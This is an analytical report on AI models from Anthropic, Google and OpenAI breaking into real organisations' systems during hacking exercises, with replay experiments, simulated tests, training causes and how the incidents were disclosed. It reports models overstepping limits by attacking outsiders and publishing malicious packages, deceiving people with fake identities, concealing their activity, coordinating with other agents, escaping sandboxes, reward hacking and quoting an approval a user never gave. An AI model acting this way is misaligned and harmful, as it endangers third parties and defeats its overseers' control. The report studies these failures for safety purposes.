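Even the original decision to stop might not have held in a longer run. Anthropic questioned the research model at different points after it had stopped, and at first every answer acknowledged that the systems were real. At a few later points, only about 10% to 30% of answers did. The run ended about 90 actions after the decision, so there was little time to see whether the model would start on another target.

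### What a small chance of stopping means over a long run

The 5.5% figure covers a stretch of up to ten actions, while Claude's runs lasted well over a thousand. Small chances of stopping add up over a long run if each decision is largely independent of the last. But if the decisions are closely correlated, a model that carries on now will probably carry on later too, and Anthropic says it could continue indefinitely.

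The following calculation, which is illustrative only, takes 5.5% of runs as stopping in the first ten actions and shows the share that would have stopped after longer periods under three assumptions. If each stretch of ten actions has an independent 5.5% chance of ending the run, the share stopped after *k* stretches is 1 − 0.945^*k*.

| Assumption | After 10 actions | After 100 actions | After 460 actions |
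|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | 5.5% | 43% | 93% |
| Half the runs have an 11% chance in each stretch; the rest never stop | 5.5% | 34% | 50% |
| Decisions are fully correlated | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The research model continued for more than 460 actions after its first attack. All three assumptions fit the ten-action result equally well, so short replays can't show which is closest to the truth. Replays of several hundred actions could help distinguish them, because under independence stops would keep accumulating at a steady rate.

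Anthropic is unsure which possibility is more likely. The other experiments suggest substantial correlation. The model writes its conclusions into the transcript and reads them back before its next action, and a single statement that the internet was simulated brought the stopping rate to zero. The momentum effect also suggests correlation. But the original run did stop after a long attack, so the model's conclusions were not permanently fixed.

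Even if independence held, the figures in the table's first row imply that half of all runs would still be attacking after about 120 actions. Opus 4.7 did most of its known damage before that point. The 5.5% also comes from a moment when the model could see a real company's name, and the chance of stopping was probably lower without that clue.

### A way to give up

The research model stopped much more often when it had an approved way to end the exercise. In the trial with an explicit quit option, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of replays. The option seems to have worked best before the model found another way to continue.

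The new instructions included the quit command, the promise of no penalty, and a note that the environment might fail. Anthropic did not test these parts separately. The note may have mattered as much as the command, since it gave the model a simple explanation for a missing target.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as a bank transfer or a change to a smart lock. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

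Claude Sonnet 4 quit 34% of the tasks under the simple offer and 72% under the explicit rule. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the simple offer to a "compulsion to act". Another language model simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores depend partly on its judgement.

The early Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried to quit without any encouragement, and after its first attempt failed, it tried seven more times. A working abort command would almost certainly have prevented this break-in, because the model first tried to quit before it started looking for other systems.

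Still, the broken exit does not explain why the model attacked an outsider, because a model that can't end a run can stop issuing commands that might hurt someone and report that it is stuck until its budget runs out. Instead, the model searched for new targets. According to Anthropic, it never considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission to attack them. When the researchers asked, it claimed authorisation in every answer and cited the CTF as the source.

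The model's brief doubts about who owned the machines did not stop it either. At action 911 it wondered whether one address was just another unrelated Windows server, but in the same passage it considered connecting to that server with a captured password hash (a scrambled form of a password). By action 1,271 it was treating the simultaneous start of a group of machines as a sign that someone had set them up for the exercise.

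Anthropic's milder view of this checkpoint is a fair judgement of its persistence. But the checkpoint did worse on permission than Opus 4.7, which was at least unsure in a quarter of its answers.

### How much clear scope and a working exit would have helped

The quit option that Anthropic tested was for failures in the environment. It would have suited the research model and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint well, because both had lost their targets. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had no obvious failure to report. Opus 4.7 could still reach its target but hadn't found the flag, and Mythos 5 thought its plan was working. For these two, the option would have needed a broader rule, such as one requiring the model to quit when it can't establish who owns a system.

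The operator's message to Opus 4.7 and the last-minute reminder to Mythos 5 support Anthropic's view in July that clear limits on scope would probably have helped. But both came in the middle of a run, close to the decision. A scope rule in the opening prompt might have had less effect, because Opus 4.7 took more than a thousand actions between reading that prompt and finding the real company. It could also have had more effect, because the model would have read it before forming a plan that it would then have to give up. Anthropic's replays don't show which of these matters more.

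In the UK AI Security Institute's test, models went out of scope even though the prompt listed what was off limits. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool, but broke that rule when the tool stopped working. The violations disappeared once the instructions also explained what to do if the tool failed. A CTF prompt may similarly need to state where the model can look for the flag and what to do if the flag isn't there.

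Anthropic's percentages describe what a model did next from points that Anthropic chose in transcripts that had already gone wrong, so they should not be read as the chance that a new exercise will end in a break-in. They also do not show why a model stopped. Opus 4.7 may have obeyed the operator's message out of concern for the company or simply because an operator had given an order, and the result would be the same.

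*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning in simulated blackmail and whistleblowing decisions. Sentences the researchers wrote by hand had small, unstable effects, and models often ignored them, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects. This casts some doubt on the results from the statements Anthropic placed in the research model's reasoning, although results of 0% and 100% are hard to dismiss as noise. The doubt applies less to the notice and the operator's message, which would also come from outside the model in a real run.

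Outsiders can't yet check whether other edits or starting points would produce different results. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations to establish the conditions of an incident and which safeguards were active. For the Claude incidents, the most useful experiment would be to rerun the exercises from the first action with a stated scope, a working exit or both, and count how often the models still target outside organisations.

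## Whether other models repeat the behaviour, and what training contributed

In a simulated version of the incidents, every Claude model that Anthropic tested took severely harmful actions in at least 12% of runs. Mythos 5 did so in 82%, far more than any other. It also tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose. Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause and found several likely contributors but no single root cause.

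### Other models in the original transcripts

Anthropic first gave the transcripts of the three main incidents to other Claude models, including two newer ones, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Each model took over just before the original one did something harmful, and continued for one turn. In a fourth test, the models took over the research model's run just after it had recognised a real company, and continued for several turns. The table shows roughly how often each model held back.

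| Starting point | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing its package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model turns to its target's neighbours | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| Research model recognises a real company | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than the original model every time, but Opus 5 did no better than the research model in that model's run. Newer models didn't always do better than older ones. When the research model was about to turn to its target's neighbours, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, more often than Mythos 5.1.

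The comparison is a little unfair to the original models. Anthropic picked these moments because the original model had gone wrong there. Each original model was also continuing its own reasoning, which may influence it more than another model's reasoning would. Anthropic also warns that one turn in another model's transcript does not reliably predict what a model would do in its own run.

When asked whether the reasoning in the transcript was biased, the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, said yes almost every time, while Mythos 5 said so in only about 23% of answers about its own run. Recognising that the systems were real was harder, and even Mythos 5.1 did so in only about 65% of its answers on the Mythos 5 transcript and 79% on the research model's.

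### Three simulated versions of the incidents

To see what models would do from the first action, Anthropic built simulations with the software it uses for its routine alignment tests. Another AI model, the auditor, makes up the results of commands and writes the messages from other people, so if the model under test publishes a malicious package, nobody receives it.

The first simulation was a CTF that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The second simulation consisted of non-hacking tasks in software engineering, machine learning and system operations that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox.

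| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much less harm than Mythos 5 in the CTF, but no less than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports 150 runs, apparently for each model, so the figures near 30% have a margin of error of about seven points. The two newest models may be no worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but these results don't suggest that they are better. Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than part of a steady trend.

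In the sandbox tests, most of the newer models made fewer attempts to get out than the older ones. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, and says it did worse than every other production model (one released for use) in all the replications. The sandbox results contradict this, because Sonnet 4.6 made attempts in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Mythos 5 stands out much more for what it did to outsiders in the CTF than for testing the limits of its sandbox.

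The third simulation imitated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Anthropic gave each model a CTF that it could not solve honestly, and told it that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. To reach the flag, a model had to:

1. break into an internal package manager and take over a machine connected to the internet;
2. upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, which would then leak an access token;
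3. use the token to read a private dataset.

Other agents had supposedly left notes on how to do this. Anthropic kept the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill.

None of the eight production models attacked. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. The uncertainty range of 26% to 52% is consistent with 19 attacks in 50 runs. If each production model also had about 50 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 6%.

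### Models that are right to suspect a simulation

In every severely harmful CTF run, the model had decided that something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

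This time, the models that suspected a simulation were right. An AI wrote the messages from the auditor's imaginary people, and they can read that way. A model that recognises the simulation may do things it would never do to a real company, in which case the rates overstate the danger. The rates could also understate it, since models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test.

Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident give some reason to think the exaggeration is modest for Mythos 5, because ordinary signs of a real system did not hold it back. No similar experiment is available for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, so the confound is more serious for them.

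The auditor also adapts to the model and tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably produces higher rates than a fixed exercise would. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permission occur together in ordinary use. The 82% is useful for comparing Mythos 5 with other models in the same test, but it does not predict how often the model would attack someone in practice.

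The behaviour is a risk even when the model guesses correctly, because a model that does damage whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake will hurt someone the first time it guesses wrong, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved by concluding less often that they were in a simulation, and by doing severe harm less often when they reached that conclusion. The second improvement matters more for outsiders, because it could still protect them when the model is mistaken.

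### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This is better evidence than any simulation, because the internet was real and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had built the setup. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated company networks. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

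Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

The Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, however. Most of the activity came from one agent (a model working on its own over many steps), and some later agents used what it had left behind. The 21% also isn't comparable with the far lower rate in Anthropic's July search, because AISI's agents all had open internet access and a very hard task.

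In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The project was myNetwork, according to SC Media, and an outsider named Sinan Can Demir warned its maintainer that the proposed change contained a program for installing malware. Mythos 5 then used another fake account to discredit Demir. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

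The maintainer refused the code. The agent had also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. It hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

The AISI case also involved concealment and coordination between agents, neither of which Anthropic had found in its own four incidents. Mythos 5 disguised what it had done after someone challenged it. It hid this from the project's maintainers but, as far as AISI reports, not from the people running the test. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

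The case also weakens the explanation that Anthropic's false statement about the network caused the earlier incidents. AISI's test included internet access by design, and Mythos 5 still targeted outsiders. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

An impossible task seems to have helped cause the behaviour here too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the intended scope. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and says it had not previously been clear that such instructions were necessary.

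### Mythos 5.1 outside the replications

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic put the model through about 4,100 simulated sessions and compared it with earlier models. It did about as well as Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on attempts to leave the sandbox, dangerous actions after deciding that a setting isn't real, and biased reasoning.

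Mythos 5.1 did less well on permission. It accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify about as readily as Mythos 5 did, and more readily than Opus 5. It was also slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a required human approval. This is a concern because a model can get better at recognising real systems and still assume, as Opus 4.7 did, that it has permission to attack them.

Mythos 5 scored these sessions, which is a concern given how it read the evidence in its own incident. But it scored every model, so the comparison between them is less vulnerable to this problem than the scores themselves.

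Real use produced a few milder cases. An outside tester gave Fable 5.1 a sandbox and access to a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that ran outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that made the compiler fetch files from outside the sandbox. Fable 5 had earlier done the same in that test. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model altered nothing outside the evaluation and didn't hide what it did. Still, it shows that a model that made no escape attempts in Anthropic's simulation can cross a boundary elsewhere.

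Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in under 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it quoted an approval that the user had never written.

### Biased reasoning in training

To find out where Mythos 5's behaviour came from, Anthropic measured biased reasoning in models going back to Claude 4. It wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tend to provoke such reasoning and ran each one five times per model. A grader scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. One model that scored badly argued that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

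| Models | Mean score (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

Anthropic concludes that its training has gradually reduced the behaviour. The company was not tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, so the improvement must be a side effect of other changes. The decline was uneven, since Mythos 5 did clearly worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line.

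The scores also make it unlikely that biased reasoning alone explains what Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5, yet they took severely harmful actions in only 22% and 39% of the simulated CTF runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios, but the gap suggests that Mythos 5 was unusual mainly in how readily it acted on a convenient conclusion.

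Anthropic then searched the records of reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards behaviour that scores well. A classifier flagged episodes in which the model noticed a rule, justified breaking it and then broke it. Depending on the model and the stage of training, it flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes. The flagged episodes were much milder than the incidents. In 42% of those from Mythos 5, the model reasoned roughly that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. It used the excuse that something wasn't real in only 0.5%.

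The rate for Mythos 5 fell from 3.4% early in RL to 2.0% near the end, and no model's rate clearly rose. Anthropic infers that its training tasks do not directly encourage biased reasoning. That is reasonable on average, but a small group of tasks could still reward the behaviour while the overall rate falls. The classifier also depends on the model writing its argument down. Mythos 5.1 had the best score in the simulated scenarios but a slightly higher rate late in training than Mythos 5, so the mild form is a poor predictor of how a model will behave when the stakes are higher.

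### Computer-use tasks with no honest solution

One small group of tasks looks much more like the incidents. In these, the model operated an imitation website or application through its graphical interface, and flaws in some tasks made the intended solution unavailable. Models responded by making up data, guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other people's accounts and bypassing logins. They sometimes justified this by saying the site was only a simulation. In one example, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then went ahead on the grounds that it was in a sandbox.

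About 0.025% of all RL episodes for Mythos 5 contained this kind of reasoning. Within the related groups of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. The rates for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were all below 0.1% late in their training.

The websites in these tasks were fake, so training could have taught Mythos 5 a habit that was harmless there but dangerous elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. The PyPI run fits this idea well. But Opus 5 had a higher rate late in its training (0.21%) than Mythos 5 and still did far less harm in the simulated CTF, so the tasks can't be the whole explanation.

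Anthropic found a related flaw while training Mythos 5.1. Some tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, so training rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin123". In more extreme cases, models created new access keys to get past the login. Anthropic then tested its production models on other computer-use tasks with a login screen and no password. Every model tried to guess or find credentials in every attempt. Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the environment in about 20% of attempts.

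Claude guessed passwords, among other techniques, in the real break-ins. Rewarding password guessing in training may have strengthened the habit, but every production model has it, so the reward doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was worse than the others.

Anthropic's review found that around half of its computer-use tasks either encouraged cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Earlier checks had missed this partly because they used older models, which could not find some of the tricks, and partly because nobody had rechecked old tasks after the checks improved.

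### The alignment training left out of Mythos 5

The best-supported contributor is a gap in what Mythos 5 learned about respecting boundaries. Anthropic had developed training tasks that taught models to do this. In one kind, it made an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. All the main incidents happened when a model had met some kind of obstacle and needed to accept failure in the same way.

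Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first with early forms of these boundary tasks and the second without them. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic had weak evidence that the boundary tasks made models lazy, and little evidence that they helped. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

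Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake made on imperfect information. It no longer thinks the tasks were a particular cause of laziness, and it believes removing them probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. Its tests at the time could not have shown the full harm, because they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its scope.

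To test the effect, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through RL, trained it with a wider set of alignment tasks, and reran the scenarios for biased reasoning.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through RL | 5.2 | 6 |
| Finished Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Trained with more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

Both versions improved on the midway copy, but the one with more alignment tasks improved about twice as much. This comparison is the closest to a controlled experiment in Anthropic's search for a cause, because both versions started from the same point.

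The comparison does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the first version. It used a larger set of tasks than Anthropic had ready at the time, and only one training run of each kind. The score also measures how a model reasons, and Anthropic did not report how often the retrained version took severely harmful actions in the simulated CTF, which would be more important.

Anthropic introduced the penalty for clarifying questions in the same version that lost the boundary tasks, and has not separated the two effects. A model that has learned to ask fewer questions might also be less likely to stop and ask who owns a system. The penalty may have made little difference, since nobody was there to answer during the CTFs, but Anthropic's comparison can't rule out that it contributed.

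### A model trained to cheat

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. A model that learns to score well by breaking the rules of its training tasks may come to break other rules too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that supports this. Models that discovered how to cheat on coding tasks in training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

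In August, Anthropic reported a more extreme version of the experiment. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL tasks that earlier models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found open to cheating. The resulting model, which is the one that attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with the software that scored it. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree.

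The experiment shows that heavy exposure to flawed tasks can produce behaviour like that in the summer's incidents. It is weaker evidence on whether such tasks produced the behaviour of Mythos 5, which was trained on a much more varied mix. A review in the spring found problems in over 10% of the tasks in Anthropic's production training, but that figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks as well as ones that models could cheat on.

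Successful cheating seems to have been rare in production training. In one large group of coding tasks, Anthropic found that models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 earned a reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 0.06%. Attempts were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models.

Unlike the model trained to cheat, Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. The prompt for that test stated that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. This may have made the attack pointless for a model trying to complete its assignment, but not for one trying to get the flag by any means. If so, Mythos 5's behaviour was closer to overzealous work on the assignment than to habitual cheating, and training against reward hacking might not have been enough to prevent it.

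## How the break-ins were found and made public

Nobody running the tests noticed any of the seven break-ins as they happened. They were found because Hugging Face caught a separate attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them. Google learned of its incidents at about the same time, but the public didn't hear of them until *The Wall Street Journal* reported them on 18 September.

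| | Claude, first three incidents | Claude, January incident | Gemini, three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | April to July | January | May |
| How the company found out | Its own search, 24 July | Its own search, August | From Irregular, late July |
| Victims told | From 27 July | By 9 September | By 18 September |
| Public told | 30 July | 9 September | 18 September |
| Time from finding out to publication | Six days | Between one and six weeks | About seven weeks |

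### How one company's alarm exposed the rest

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it before anyone had said who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had not known about the attack until Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and made it public. According to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, OpenAI said this account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

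Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and told Irregular the results on 27 July. Irregular then told the other affected laboratories. Within about two weeks, one victim's alarm had led to the discovery of six break-ins at other organisations, the oldest about three months old.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argued that Anthropic would not have known about its incidents without OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic's timeline supports this. Anthropic called its review "proactive", which is accurate in that no victim had complained, but a competitor's accident prompted the review.

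The victims did not raise the alarm either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the first three Claude break-ins as "undetected". It is not publicly known whether the third party in the January incident or the three companies that Gemini entered noticed anything. PyPI's automated systems removed Claude's malicious package, but nothing published suggests that anyone traced it to Anthropic as a result.

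In *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, McKay (2026) asked why, if Gemini realised in May that it had gone too far, researchers took until midsummer to notice or to tell Google. Neither Google nor Irregular has explained the delay. The most likely explanation is that nobody read the transcript in which Gemini recognised what it had done. Victims still need to be told about an intrusion when a model stops on its own, even though stopping spares them further damage.

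Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was troubled that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to have detected the incidents as they happened. "It seems like they weren't even looking," Chiodo said. According to CTech, Anthropic replied that it did have real-time monitoring but had not configured it for this scenario because of the misunderstanding with its testing partner. The misunderstanding explains the lapse but doesn't excuse it, because monitoring is meant to catch wrong assumptions about the environment, and Anthropic had set up its monitoring assuming the environment was sealed.

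### What the first search missed

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It started on Thursday 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It began notifying the victims the following Monday, so they remained unaware over the weekend, when stolen credentials might still have worked.

Anthropic searched the transcripts with AI agents, a method it calls agentic search, because no team of people could have read that many in a day. In September it disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It had come across them in August while assembling material for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet properly started, and found the January incident when it scanned them.

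ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes the missed transcripts to Anthropic's reliance on AI, but that may be only part of the explanation. The July figure covered runs that Anthropic thought could have gone online. The missed transcripts "also turned out" to have had access, which suggests that they were never on the list of runs to review. If so, human reviewers working from that list would have missed them too, though AI could still be responsible if the agents drew up the list. Anthropic has not said how many transcripts it missed.

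It then searched far more widely, covering roughly 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as in July. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are copies of a model that handle part of a larger task. The scan had two stages:

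1. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The scan found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Finding the known cases is a useful check, but with only four of them, a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find them all about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it ran the scan, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

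As the reviewer, Claude might also have missed transcripts containing convincing arguments that the environment was simulated. Some of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 case when tested on the incident transcripts, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, although the scan did find that case.

The statement about severity also does not rule out milder incidents, and Anthropic disclosed two in October, neither of which involved a break-in. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. In the other, a Claude model submitted forms to a government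 website when it should have stopped before that step.

### What Google knew, and when

Google learned of the Gemini incidents from Irregular, which told the affected laboratories in late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) dates this to the end of the month. Irregular did not know about the open connection before Anthropic found it, so Google probably heard between 27 and 31 July.

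It is less clear when the three companies found out. Google's Heather Adkins said "we ensured the three entities were made aware", but did not say when. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular also said affected parties had been notified, again without giving a date. The companies are very unlikely to have heard from either Google or Irregular within two months of the break-ins, and they might have heard as late as September.

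Google also reportedly told the US government, but it did not tell the public. McKay, citing *The New York Times*, writes that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because it did not consider them a case of misalignment.

Other laboratories went public more quickly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its own Irregular incident on 4 August. Irregular had told OpenAI about it six days earlier. Anthropic also took six days from its discovery to its first report. Meta had gone public by the end of August.

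Constantin argues that these announcements, spread over seven weeks, made one supplier's problem look like a series of separate escapes. The article places all of the incidents in May, which doesn't match the dates Anthropic or Meta gave, but the point about public perception holds. Anyone counting affected laboratories in August would have left out Google.

### Whether Google should have spoken sooner

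Jack Cable, chief executive of the AI security startup Corridor, told the *Journal* that Google seemed to be trying to "hide behind the norms" of vulnerability disclosure. Under those norms, someone who finds a flaw in a company's software tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before going public, because early publicity would help attackers. Cable called the Gemini case "a very different problem". Google's own model had used a weakness to break in, and Google could have described the model's conduct without naming the victims or revealing how to enter their systems.

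In Google's defence, an announcement in August would have added little to anyone's immediate safety, because the victims and the government knew, Irregular was fixing the fault, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published warnings about essentially the same one. Xinhua's summary of the *Journal*'s report also describes three separate test runs. If that is right, Gemini withdrew on three occasions, which makes Google's favourable view of Gemini's conduct more plausible.

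Google made publication depend on whether it judged its own model to be misaligned, and outsiders can't check that judgement without the facts Google withheld. Anthropic could have used the same test to justify saying nothing in July, when it too thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure. It would then have had less reason to commission the further work that changed its mind.

TechSpot accused Google in a headline of keeping the hacks quiet "for months", which is a little harsh if the delay is counted from when Google found out, about seven weeks before it confirmed them. TechSpot also noted that neither Google nor the other companies had publicly apologised.

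### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had acted, "arguably reasonably", on a false description they had been given of their surroundings. It acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of failure was not sharp, and that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have.

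Six weeks later, after running experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier account and classed Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment. It also admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because its only evidence was Claude's own statements. It said it made the error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

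The Record had raised this objection when the July report came out. It pointed out that Anthropic's reconstruction relied partly on the models' own commentary, and quoted the company's earlier research finding that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". The Record took this to mean that such commentary is rarely accurate, which is a stronger claim than the quotation makes. Still, the earlier research was enough, without new experiments, to show Anthropic that Claude's stated beliefs were weak evidence.

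Anthropic also had some warning about the behaviour itself, as it says it had described milder forms in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a business simulation after previously calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Those findings should have made a purely operational explanation less convincing in July.

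The revision added a cause, but Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two explanations are compatible, because either a sealed environment or a more careful model would have been enough to protect outsiders. Anthropic also says the incidents are more severe examples of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment.

Anthropic blames its wish to publish quickly for both the incomplete search and the premature explanation. But delay does not guarantee a better account, as Google had about seven weeks and released a few sentences.

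### Publicity and framing

Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, questioned whether Anthropic's July report was partly marketing. A company that sells AI models may benefit from a story about its models being powerful enough to break into businesses. Esteban Kolsky, an analyst at the firm, said the report read as though Anthropic was "talent measuring to OpenAI". The firm also interpreted Anthropic's remark that its latest model had stopped by itself as a sales pitch.

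Boasting about hacking skill doesn't fit the July report well, because Anthropic stressed how basic Claude's techniques were. The complaint about the comparison with OpenAI is fairer. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed four ways in which its own incidents differed, all of them favourable to Anthropic:

- It had found the incidents through its own review.
- Its models had used an open connection and had not broken out.
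- The failure was mainly operational.
- Its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target.

Only the second point still fully holds. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic itself revised the third point, and later replays showed that the decision to stop was probably lucky.

The September report is much harder to read as an advertisement, because it singled out Mythos 5, a production model, as unusually badly behaved and published the transcript so that others could test that conclusion. Anthropic still has an interest in the findings, because it cites the difficulty of assessing alignment as a reason to support "pacing" frontier AI development, a coordinated slowdown to let safety research keep up.

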